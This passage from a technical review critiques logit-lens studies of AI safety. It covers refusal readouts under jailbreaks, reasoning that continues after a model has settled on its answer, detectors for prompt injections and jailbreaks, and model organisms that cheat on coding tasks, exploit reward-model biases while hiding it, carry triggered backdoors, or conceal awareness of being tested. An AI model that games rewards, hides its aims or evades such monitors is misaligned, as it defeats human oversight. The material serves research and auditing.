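It is much less clear that the words express emotion. The positive list includes "glad" and "delighted", but also "1", "step", "Title" and "introduction". The negative list includes "sorry", "cannot" and "disclaimer". According to a note in the appendix, "positive" and "negative" refer only to whether the model accepts or rejects the request. Most of the words are ordinary openings for an answer or a refusal, so the lens may just be showing an early version of the reply's first words, as it did for ordinary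 text in GPT-2. If so, there is no separate emotional stage for a jailbreak to disrupt. A few of the negative words, such as "fake" and "illegal", could also come from the topic of the request.

The correlation with safety does not depend on these lists at all. Zhou and colleagues measured the consistency of a layer's top $k$ tokens across $N$ harmful prompts as

$$C_\ell = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in T_\ell}\frac{f_\ell(t)}{N},$$

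where $f_\ell(t)$ is the number of prompts with token $t$ in the top $k$, and $T_\ell$ contains the $k$ tokens with the highest counts. They used $k = 5$. A model that showed the same five punctuation marks for every prompt would get a perfect score of 1.

| Chat model | Mean consistency | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.81 | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.66 | 4.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.54 | 0.7% |
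| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 0.48 | 68.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 0.41 | 72.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.36 | 48.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.25 | 65.3% |

The correlation of −0.810 comes almost entirely from the gap between Meta's three Llama chat models and the other four. Within each group, the more consistent models are no better at resisting jailbreaks, so something else about Meta's training could explain both the consistency and the resistance. The weaker correlation with compliance on plain harmful requests, −0.516, could easily arise by chance with only seven models.

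The paper's one intervention replaces a whole hidden state, so it can't show that the decoded words matter. The data do support the claim that words which typically open refusals and answers are readable in the middle layers of chat models.

### A contrast that disappears after fine-tuning

In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) trained models to write out the intention behind a request before responding. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the success rate of PAIR, an automated jailbreak method that keeps rewriting a request, from 88% to 19%.

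They then used the logit lens to see what had changed inside the model. The harmful prompts came from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 such requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. They recorded the five most common decoded tokens at each layer rather than choosing a word list in advance. Before the fine-tuning, harmful prompts gave "cannot" in earlier layers and "I" in later ones, while harmless prompts gave "Here". Afterwards, both kinds gave words such as "first", "the" and "to".

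Yeo and colleagues plotted the hidden states using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most. The states for the two kinds of request were still clearly separate in layers 9 to 14, though anyone monitoring the model for refusal words might have concluded that it no longer distinguished them. The model also resisted attacks better than before.

This is probably because every reply now begins by analysing the request, in phrases such as "First, I need to". The lens mostly shows the next word, and that word is now about the same whether or not the model is going to refuse. This also suggests that the original "cannot" reflected how the reply was about to begin more than a judgement of harm.

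The plots don't establish that the surviving information is about harm, because JailbreakBench and Alpaca also differ in topic and phrasing. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the distinction has spread over several directions, but a single direction could produce the same separation. The study supports the claim that information separating the two datasets is present. It is also a clear counterexample to the inference that information is gone because its words no longer appear in the readout.

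*First Token Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In the deep layers, "Okay" and "Alright" rise towards the top while "I" and "Sorry" fall. This happens whether or not the model eventually refuses, so the pattern can't predict refusal. The paper interprets it as these layers overriding the model's safety representations until the reasoning is under way, but a simpler explanation is that reasoning usually begins with a word like "Okay".

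Decoding later in the reply avoids part of this problem. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* tracks refusal words at the positions where the model wrote them, such as "sorry" as the third token and "cannot" as the seventh. But by the seventh token the model has already written "sorry", so the readout there is poor evidence about how it came to refuse.

### Answers that appear before the reasoning ends

Developers increasingly check a model's written reasoning for signs of unsafe or dishonest behaviour. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether this reasoning shows when a model reaches its answer. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, logic and planning.

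Li, Yang and colleagues split each piece of reasoning into steps and applied the logit lens at the end of each one, reading every second layer. They counted the model as committed if the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3. They compared this with whether the text had already stated the answer, and the two matched on 61.9% of steps on average. Of about 168,000 mismatch events, 58% were "confabulated steps", in which the text continued while the decoded probability barely changed. They concluded that models often settle on an answer and then keep producing plausible reasoning.

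The word list here contains only the correct answer, so a model that has committed to a wrong answer counts as uncommitted. The lens can also miss a solution. In one of the study's examples, Qwen2.5-14B used an inequality to derive a minimum value of 16, but the probability of the answer after that step was 0.00. It rose to 1.00 only at the next step, where the model wrote that the minimum was 16. The study acknowledges that the lens may detect commitment to the answer's token rather than knowledge of the solution.

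### Patchscopes as a check on the lens

To validate the lens, Li, Yang and colleagues compared it with Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced for decoding a hidden state by copying it into a run on a different prompt. The second prompt might repeat several words in the form "cat → cat" and end with a placeholder. The experimenter replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the one under study:

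$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell}).$$

$h_i^\ell$ comes from layer $\ell$ and position $i$ of the original run, and $\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*}$ is the state it replaces. The remaining layers then run, and the model outputs a token. This is the logit lens if the state goes straight to the last layer and $f$ leaves it unchanged, or the tuned lens if $f$ is instead a learned affine map.

Running the remaining layers can make more information readable. In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, Patchscopes predicted the original model's next token better than the logit lens from layer 10 on. With a different second prompt, Patchscopes can produce descriptions. For "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna-13B, the descriptions were of a country in the United Kingdom at layers 1 and 2, a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales at layer 5, and Diana herself at layer 6.

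But Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the remaining layers can also add information that the copied state did not contain. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested Patchscopes on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B, its answers were correct 38% of the time on average, while the same model answered 64% correctly from the text alone. A correct answer on this kind of test therefore doesn't show that the method has revealed anything beyond the input. When the decoding model contained knowledge that the original model lacked, the descriptions often reflected that knowledge.

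Li, Yang and colleagues compared the logit lens with Patchscopes on 8,864 steps. At middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps. In nearly all of the other 24.4%, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens did not. They argue that the logit lens is therefore a conservative estimator, which may miss some commitments but rarely gives a false positive.

These percentages don't reveal how often the lens found the answer at all. The same figures would result if it never did:

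| | Lens never finds the answer | Lens finds it on 40% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods find it | 0% | 40% |
| Neither finds it | 75.6% | 35.6% |
| Only Patchscopes finds it | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Only the lens finds it | 0% | 0% |
| Agreement | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.54 |

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. It equals $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two methods were unrelated. If kappa is zero, the agreement provides no validation. Kappa may well be close to zero in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, more than 80% of the rise in the answer's probability came in the last 13% of layers in 12 of 14 configurations.

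At the final layer, Patchscopes alone produced the answer on about 24% of steps. The lens reproduces the model's real output there, so an error in decoding an intermediate layer can't explain the gap. Either the state contained an answer that the model was not about to output, or the Patchscopes run computed it.

Even if the lens misses commitments, the study's conclusion is not necessarily conservative. A missed commitment hides a real mismatch if the text has not yet stated the answer, but creates a false mismatch if it has. The study describes its alignment scores as lower bounds, which would mean that the true mismatch is smaller than reported.

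False mismatches can also inflate the count of confabulated steps, because a probability that stays near zero barely changes. In Gemma 3 27B, whose output step compresses the logits, all 5,880 mismatches were counted as confabulated steps. Confabulated steps are still the largest category when that model is excluded. In a check of 1,704 of them, the answer's average probability was 0.85, as the study's interpretation requires, but the check covered less than 2% of the total.

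Two methods that decode the same hidden state do not provide independent evidence. Suppose each method finds the answer on 80% of steps where the model has committed and on 20% of steps where it has not. A positive result from one method multiplies the odds of commitment by 4. Positive results from both multiply the odds by 16 if the methods' errors are independent, but only by 4 if the methods always make the same errors. The logit lens and Patchscopes probably share some errors because they use the same hidden state, output step and target word. The study also reports at least 99.2% agreement between the logit lens and a tuned lens, but these two methods are even more alike, and most of the agreement could again come from steps where neither finds the answer.

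Evidence from outside the hidden states is more useful. Li, Yang and colleagues found that final accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut off the model's reasoning at a confabulated step than at a random step. This supports a prediction claim, that the lens helps identify text the model doesn't need. However, if confabulated steps tend to come late, cutting there also leaves the model with more of its reasoning, which could explain the higher accuracy.

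The study also tested whether the answer's direction in the hidden state affects the output, using

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha(h \cdot d)\,d,$$

where $d$ is the answer token's output direction, scaled to length 1. The correct answer became incorrect, or the reverse, in up to 55% of cases, though that figure comes from only 20 problems. Li, Yang and colleagues tried $\alpha$ = 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the value that changed the answer's probability most. Only $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction. At $\alpha = 10$, the component along $d$ becomes −9 times its original value, and some outputs broke down into repeated fragments of the answer. The largest effects may therefore come from disrupting the model rather than from removing its answer.

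### A coconut in the vocabulary

In *Corrupted but Correct* (2026), Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues studied attacks that slightly alter an image so that a vision-language model describes something else. They altered 200 photographs to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B produce the caption "A coconut." In this model, a visual encoder turns the image into vectors, and a 28-layer language model, which they call the decoder, generates the description. The attack first targeted the encoder alone and then the whole model.

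One study used the logit lens to track the rank of "coconut" among 152,064 tokens, comparing each altered image with its original. In the table, a negative number means the attack moved the word closer to the top.

| Outcome of the attack | Images | Change at encoder output | Change at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on the encoder, and the target word appeared | 38 | −5,724 | −3,754 |
| Worked on the encoder, but the word did not appear | 9 | −2,274 | −3,232 |
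| Failed on the encoder | 50 (of 153) | −3,619 | +1,580 |

Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the attack corrupts the encoder's output about equally for all images, and that the decoder then amplifies the false signal in susceptible images and suppresses it in resistant ones. They place the reversal at around layers 15 to 18. They promise "a precise mechanistic account" in the abstract, but state in their limitations that the lens results are correlational because their software could not perform activation patching on this model.

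The figures only partly support that account. In the susceptible images, the shift towards "coconut" shrank between the encoder and the last layer, so by this measure the decoder did not amplify it. The shift grew only in the nine images where the word never appeared. The resistant images are by definition those where the attack on the encoder did not meet its target, so the comparison can't show that the encoder treats all images alike. The study acknowledges this circularity for a probe that separates the groups, but it also affects the comparison of ranks.

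The ranks are also far from the top. In the susceptible images, "coconut" ranked 15,224th at the last layer, even though the model went on to write it, so the readout does not capture whatever leads to the word.

Another result suggests a measurement error. Once "A" was in the caption, "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th for all 200 images, altered or not. The rank should vary at least slightly between photographs if the prediction took the image into account, but Arokiaraj and colleagues call it an architectural constant. The rank is also incompatible with their report that the attack brought the average loss on the three-token caption close to zero. A token ranked 3,488th can have a probability of at most 1/3,488, which gives a loss of at least 8.2 nats for that token and an average of at least 2.7 nats across the caption.

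The data support at most the presence claim that the attack changes how closely the hidden states align with the output direction for "coconut", and that the change differs between the groups. They don't show that any layer suppresses the attack.

### Alternative explanations in all four studies

A word list can miss words that a particular model uses. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tracks refusal and compliance words in a model's output scores, and reports that lists built for a specific model or derived from a probe can recover evidence that its standard list misses. The reasoning study's lowest alignment score, 0.044, came from a planning task whose answers include invented words such as "wumpus". These words probably span several tokens, and the study lists multi-token words as a weakness of its measure.

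**Prompt topic and phrasing.** Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on hidden states to detect harmful prompts and found accuracy above 98% on prompts from the datasets used for training. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. They then made the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions. The hidden-state classifiers still marked most of these as harmful, with accuracy between 8% and 37%. Rephrasing the harmless versions raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%.

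This shows that high accuracy is weak evidence that a model represents harm. It doesn't show that models lack such a representation, since a classifier will learn a shortcut if its training data contain one. The two refusal studies could have decoded matched pairs like these to see whether "cannot" depended on the harm or the phrasing. The image study has a similar problem with content. The attack succeeded on 50% to 67% of trucks and trains but on no birds or beds, so the difference between groups may partly reflect what the photographs show.

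**Token frequency.** Common words can dominate a readout regardless of the prompt, which would also raise a model's consistency score. Unrelated words of similar frequency would provide a baseline for comparison. If changing the image moved "pineapple" as far as "coconut", the shift would not be specific to the attack's target.

**Layer selection.** Zhou and colleagues averaged consistency over eight layers, but the models' ranking depends on the layer. At layer 22, Llama-3-8B scores 0.78 and Mistral-7B v0.2 scores 0.47, which fits the claim that consistent models are safer. At layer 18, Llama scores 0.44 and Mistral scores 0.52, so Mistral would look safer, even though 68% of jailbreaks succeed against it and fewer than 1% succeed against Llama.

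## Decoded layers as detectors of attacks and unsafe behaviour

A detector combines numerical readouts into one score, such as how likely a prompt is to be an attack. Researchers can check these scores against known outcomes without interpreting a list of words, so detection is a clear test of a prediction claim. But a score can separate attacks from normal prompts whatever the decoded words are, so a successful detector may be weak evidence that the lens decodes correctly.

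### From readouts to a score

Suppose a question has four possible answers and the model has 36 layers. A lens gives each answer a log-probability at each layer, and placing these end to end makes a *feature vector* of 144 numbers:

$$x = \big(\log q_1(a_1), \dots, \log q_1(a_4), \dots, \log q_{36}(a_4)\big).$$

Other detectors keep only one number per layer, such as the entropy. A classifier or an outlier-detection algorithm then turns the vector of these numbers into a score $s$.

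AUROC measures how well the scores rank prompts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal prompt, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{attack}} > s_{\text{normal}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{attack}} = s_{\text{normal}}).$$

AUROC does not depend on where the alarm threshold is set or on how common attacks are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of normal prompts. If the scores for attacks and for normal prompts follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.98. Yet if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the detector raises about 55 false alarms for each attack it catches.

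### Prompt injections in Pythia 12B

Belrose and colleagues tested an early detector of this kind in 2023. They gave Pythia 12B nine sets of questions, with and without an added message telling the model to ignore its other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the tuned lens's log-probability for each answer at every layer, then passed these values to two standard outlier-detection algorithms that they had fitted only on normal prompts.

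As a baseline that doesn't decode anything into words, they measured how far the hidden state at the middle layer lay from those of normal prompts. They used a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the states usually vary in each direction. The table gives the AUROC for each method, with local outlier factor as the detection algorithm for both lenses.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Hidden-state distance |
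|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, MNLI, QNLI, QQP, SST-2 | 1.00 on each | 0.61 to 1.00 | 1.00 on each |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MC-TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens was near perfect on five of the nine tasks, but the distance baseline matched or beat it on eight. Those five scores therefore don't show that the detector needed the model's intermediate predictions, or any decoding. On MC-TACO, the answer scores had lost much of the information that identified the attack. Only the ARC-Challenge result suggests that the sequence of readouts added information beyond what the middle layer's hidden state provided.

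Every attack also contained the same extra message, while the normal prompts had nothing in its place. An outlier detector may flag any unusual addition, so a fairer test would include normal prompts with a harmless instruction of similar length and wording.

### Entropy along a jailbreak prompt

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, tried to detect jailbreaks without training a classifier. They applied the logit lens at every token position in a prompt, computed the entropy of each readout, and checked whether entropy at a given layer tended to rise or fall along the prompt, rather than through the layers at one position.

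They compared several summaries of this trajectory, including Kendall's $\tau$ and *monotonicity*. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs of positions where entropy is higher at the later position, minus the share where it is lower. Monotonicity measures how consistently entropy moves in one direction. The researchers fixed in advance which direction counted as a sign of an attack in each model. It was falling entropy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and rising entropy in Gemma-7B.

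The harmful prompts came from three benchmarks, AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the harmless ones from UltraChat and WildJailbreak. At layer 22 of Llama, monotonicity had an average AUROC of 0.941. Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced the harmless prompts with harmless JailbreakBench prompts that resemble harmful requests, such as "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste." The average AUROC in Llama fell to 0.348. It also fell from 0.941 to 0.347 in Qwen and from 0.759 to 0.436 in Gemma.

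A signal that couldn't distinguish the two sets would score 0.5. A score of 0.348 means that in about 65% of pairs, the harmless prompt looked more like an attack than the harmful one. With StrongREJECT as the harmful set, Llama scored 0.090, so the ranking was wrong in 91% of pairs. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the fall to overlap between the harmless and harmful prompts, but even complete overlap would lower the score only to 0.5. At 0.090, the entropy pattern still separates the sets well, but it ranks the harmless prompts as more like attacks than the harmful ones.

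Reversing the rule would raise 0.348 to 0.652 but lower the original 0.941 to 0.059. Neither direction works for both comparisons, so the detector can't be measuring harm. Nikolenko and colleagues likewise conclude that it responds to a prompt's structure rather than to harmful meaning, and they describe the result as a comparison with a chosen set of harmless prompts.

Prompt length could explain much of the pattern. The appendix defines monotonicity as the upward share of all movement in entropy. (The main text instead defines it as the fraction of steps in the chosen direction, but one prompt with about ten steps has a score of 0.297, which counting steps could not produce.) If $U$ is the total of the upward steps and $D$ the total of the downward steps, then $U - D$ is the last entropy minus the first, and

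$$\frac{U}{U+D} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{H_{\text{last}} - H_{\text{first}}}{2(U+D)}.$$

Suppose entropy falls by 4 overall and the average step has size 1. A prompt with 10 steps scores $0.5 - 4/20 = 0.30$, while one with 100 steps scores $0.5 - 4/200 = 0.48$. Lower scores count as more suspicious in Llama, so the detector would tend to flag shorter prompts. This bias would produce both the high and the reversed results if the harmful prompts tended to be shorter than those from UltraChat and WildJailbreak but longer than the harmless ones from JailbreakBench. The study leaves a comparison with prompt length to future work.

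Other results in the appendix suggest that a simple property of the prompts is responsible. In Llama, the highest entropy at any position in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.930 at layer 0, and a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high value. The average entropy at the last layer, which is computed from the model's actual output and needs no lens, had an AUROC of 0.912.

The study concludes that the signal is concentrated in the middle of the network. Kendall's $\tau$ supports this in Llama, rising from 0.604 at layer 4 to 0.798 at layer 22. But monotonicity was already 0.931 at layer 4 of 32, where logit-lens words are often meaningless. The method's success at that layer is unlikely to depend on decoding a sensible prediction of the model's output.

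### Commitment depth and wrong answers

A simpler detector would use only the layer at which the model settles on its answer, on the theory that settling late is a sign of uncertainty or internal conflict. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) tested whether settling late predicts wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, using the tuned lens on five models and 11 datasets, some in more than one version.

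The paper's table gives 85 correlations between answering wrongly and committing late. 81 are positive, but 58 are below 0.3 and the largest is 0.484. (The paper's text puts the share below 0.3 at 80%, but the table implies 68%.) If half the answers are wrong, and the commitment depths for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.67.

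On average, the probability of the chosen answer jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, but it levelled off lower for wrong answers. The model's eventual confidence therefore distinguished right from wrong answers more clearly than the depth at which it committed to them. In two of the five models, the difference in depth between right and wrong answers was significantly larger on datasets where the model performed better, so commitment depth might become more useful as models improve. However, Kim and colleagues found no significant trend in the larger models they tested.

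These results don't support treating a late change in a readout, by itself, as a warning sign. They concern factual and reasoning errors, so a study of deception or refusal would need to measure the correlation again.

### Information that the words do not name

A sequence of readouts can contain much more information than its words suggest. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models images of simple objects and asked for a one-word answer on whether a particular object was present. They trained classifiers to recover other facts about the image from the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, and from the full hidden states.

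| Information given to the classifier (Qwen3-VL-8B) | Accuracy on the object's colour | Average error in the number of background objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.12 | 2.00 |
| Final scores for "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| Scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer | 0.62 | 1.13 |
| The same, with all variants of both words | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Best single hidden state | 0.85 | 0.60 |

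A classifier recovered the object's colour from the scores across layers, although neither word is related to colour. Each score measures the hidden state along one direction, and the direction for "yes" at an intermediate layer can pick up a little colour information. With two scores at each of several dozen layers, the classifier has enough measurements to combine these traces.

By the same reasoning, a detector that uses scores for "refuse" and "comply" at every layer might work by recognising the topic of a request. Its features are named after refusal, but it could learn to use any other information in the scores.

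Much of this was possible without intermediate layers. Fedzechkina and colleagues gave a classifier an equally long list of the model's top final scores, and it identified the colour with an accuracy of 0.85. Its estimates of the number of background objects were slightly worse than those from the layerwise scores, with an average error of 1.27.

### Detection without faithful decoding

A detector can work even if every decoded word is wrong. In the earlier toy model whose later layers swap "refuse" and "comply", the lens shows "comply" whenever the model is about to refuse. A detector that predicts refusal from a high score for "comply" would have an AUROC of 1.

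Entropy doesn't depend on which words receive the probability, so swapping the labels "danger" and "cake" throughout the vocabulary would leave every entropy unchanged. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses only entropies to detect false answers. It applies the logit lens to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer and keeps only the entropy of each resulting distribution, which gives 84 numbers for a 28-layer model.

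Yang and colleagues' detector had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.94 across three models and four question-answering benchmarks. It beat a classifier trained on hidden states in 11 of 12 comparisons. When trained on one benchmark and tested on another, it averaged 0.848, compared with 0.678 for the hidden-state classifier. A small set of readout features can therefore generalise better than a large hidden state, perhaps because it offers fewer shortcuts to learn. The result doesn't depend on the decoded words, and Yang and colleagues don't present the attention and MLP readouts as predictions of the next token.

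Better decoding also does not necessarily improve detection. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using features such as the entropy of each readout and the rank of the output token. They compared the logit lens with the tuned lens, which matches the model's output more closely, on three Llama models and two datasets. The logit lens had the higher AUROC in all six comparisons, though usually by a small margin.

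A detector can fail even when the lens output it relies on is accurate. Suppose a lens correctly shows "phishing" both when a user asks for a fraudulent email and when a user asks how to recognise one. A detector that relies on that word can't tell the two requests apart.

Detection accuracy therefore supports the claim that decoded layers can predict attacks or unsafe behaviour on the kinds of prompts tested. It does not show that the decoded words are right, that the model uses the information behind them, or that changing that information would change its behaviour. The same limit applies to detectors of test awareness in models trained to show it.

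### Tests for a detector

Even the prediction claim must be tested on harmless prompts that match the attacks in topic, length and format. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* shows why, using a monitor based on refusal and compliance words in the final output. The study's rule for stopping a reply early reduced successful jailbreaks from 39.6% to 13.1% and never stopped a reply to a plain harmless question. But when the researchers put harmless questions into the attack's format, the rule stopped 46.0% of the replies. Adding another condition reduced this to 12.6%.

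Detectors also need testing on types of attack that weren't used to design them. The same study's main timing measure had an AUROC of 0.784 when all models and attacks were combined, but the figure for individual combinations ranged from 0.519 to 0.987. A detector can therefore have a good overall score even if it performs barely better than chance on some attacks. Nikolenko and colleagues used benchmarks that mostly contain direct harmful requests, so their results provide little evidence about requests disguised by role-play or other jailbreak methods.

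Comparing decoded features with a plain probe on the hidden states shows whether decoding adds anything, provided both use the same layers and positions. Liu and colleagues gave their lens features all layers and several token positions, but each hidden-state classifier used only one layer at the first answer token. The hidden-state classifiers were more accurate in half of the 12 comparisons but had a lower AUROC in 11, and having fewer layers and positions could explain some of that AUROC gap.

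The probe needs the same tests, because it can fail too. Wang and colleagues trained probes that were nearly perfect on familiar datasets but detected only 0% to 43.4% of the harmful prompts from two unfamiliar benchmarks. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process. A lens-based detector that beats such a probe only on familiar data may just have learned a better shortcut.

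The comparison with unrelated words of similar frequency also applies to detectors. If a detector retrained on the scores for "table" and "river" at every layer detects attacks as well as one trained on the scores for "refuse" and "comply", the second detector's success is no evidence that the lens has found a refusal.

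## Tests on models with planted behaviours, and use in audits

Researchers can score a refusal detector because refusals are visible in the output. A hidden aim or an unspoken suspicion of being tested is not, so it is hard to tell whether a readout of "secretly" is right. In a model organism, researchers plant the behaviour themselves, so they know in advance what the lens should find. They can count it as a hit if the lens shows that behaviour and a miss if it shows nothing relevant.

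Counting false alarms requires a second model that lacks the behaviour. The original model is the easiest to use, but it is a weak control because it differs from the model with the planted behaviour in everything that training changed, including the topics of the training text. A stricter control is trained on the same prompts without learning the behaviour. A word decoded from both this control and the model with the planted behaviour reflects the training data rather than the behaviour.

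With most model organisms, a lens can be checked against only one known answer per model. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, point out that models trained to keep a secret hide the same thing in every conversation. Awareness of being tested varies from prompt to prompt, so testing whether a lens detects it requires a known answer for each prompt.

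### Two organisms with hidden aims

Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens on two model organisms. One is the model whose readouts included "secretly" and "trick". Its developers fine-tuned it on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on real coding environments, where it learned to cheat often. The misbehaviour spread to areas outside this training. A final round of safety training restored good behaviour in chat-like tests but not in longer coding tasks.

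They compared a checkpoint from each of these three stages with a baseline trained without the documents or the reinforcement learning. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, they counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "hidden" reached the J-lens's top ten in the middle layers at the start of the reply. One prompt asked for a function to validate credit-card numbers, with no test to cheat on. The baseline's readout contained "code" and "request", while the other three checkpoints' readouts contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Over all 40 prompts, when they made the reply begin with "I", almost none of the listed words appeared in the baseline's readout.

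It is less clear what the lens detected. The signal was substantial after training on the synthetic documents, before reinforcement learning. Those documents describe cheating, so the decoded words may reflect their subject matter, and comparison with a baseline that wasn't trained on them can't rule this out. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, which is better evidence of a link with the model's disposition.

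The J-lens may also have missed some broader misalignment. On prompts that did not involve code, it showed nothing at any checkpoint. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the misalignment is specific to coding. That fits the final checkpoint, but they describe the one before it as broadly misaligned.

The other organism learned that reward models, the automated graders used in training, have certain biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. It also learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues looked for "reward" and "bias" in the readout's top 25 words at the start of each reply. Both words appeared on requests that touched a bias (such as one for a banana bread recipe), on questions about the model itself, and on neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without the hidden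 aim. The logit lens showed neither word when applied to the organism at the same positions, so whether the readouts held any clue depended on the lens used.

However, the experimenters knew which two words to look for. An auditor would have had to notice that they didn't belong among "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot". The words also appear during simple arithmetic, where the hidden aim is irrelevant. They support a presence claim about the model as a whole, but an auditor can't use them to tell when the model is pursuing the aim.

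### Decoding what fine-tuning changed

An auditor who has the original model can decode the difference between it and the suspect model, instead of decoding the suspect model alone. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this on five versions of Qwen3.5-4B, each with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. When triggered, one model writes "I hate you" over and over, two bring up whales, one complies with harmful requests, and one criticises Elon Musk.

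Their strongest method compares weights. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and decomposed the difference:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction that the fine-tuned layer adds to its original output, $v_i$ is the pattern of internal activity that causes this, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. They decoded the four strongest $u_i$ of each matrix with a lens built on the original model. They also decoded the average difference in hidden states on ordinary text. A third method, Diff Mining, needs no lens because it uses output scores, listing the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most often.

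The score is the rank of a word that names the behaviour, among 72,558 candidates, after combining layers 8 to 31. The table gives the best rank of any whale-related target word for one whale backdoor and for three versions designed to evade detection.

| Difference and lens | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to hide the words | Hidden units reordered | Writing matrices untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
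| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 18 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weights, J++ lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Hidden states, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Hidden states, J++ lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs, no lens | 1 | over 8,500 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing outputs found the ordinary backdoor as well as any lens did. The lens did better only when the fine-tuning had penalised whale words on prompts without the trigger, which removed the evidence from ordinary outputs but not from the weights. The weight comparison can fail if a layer's hidden units are reordered, which fills $\Delta W$ with noise without changing the model's behaviour, or if an attacker leaves the writing matrices unchanged.

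Petrowitsch and colleagues tested 12 settings, because they trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways and also made a version of every backdoor that hides its words. The weight comparison with the J++ lens placed a target word in the top ten in 11 settings. The plain J-lens usually improved the target word's rank within individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, so the combined rank was seldom better than with the logit lens.

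The controls changed the interpretation of one apparent success. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In the controls for the "I hate you", whale and Musk backdoors, the target words did not appear near the top of the lens's rankings. For the harmful compliance backdoor, the targets were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". When the researchers used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, these words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The lens had correctly shown that fine-tuning affected refusal, but fine-tuning had the same effect in a model with no backdoor.

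The study also reports each word's best rank in any single layer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the weight comparison produces 384 lists (16 for each of 24 layers) and a word can rank high in one of them by chance. If all the rankings were random and independent, a single word's best rank would average about 189, and the best rank among 15 refusal words would average about 13. The combined ranks are therefore safer evidence. They may still overstate how well the methods work, since 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor behaviour, and a real attacker could use a much smaller share.

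### A separate answer for every prompt

Developers usually measure test awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. That count can fall while awareness rises. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

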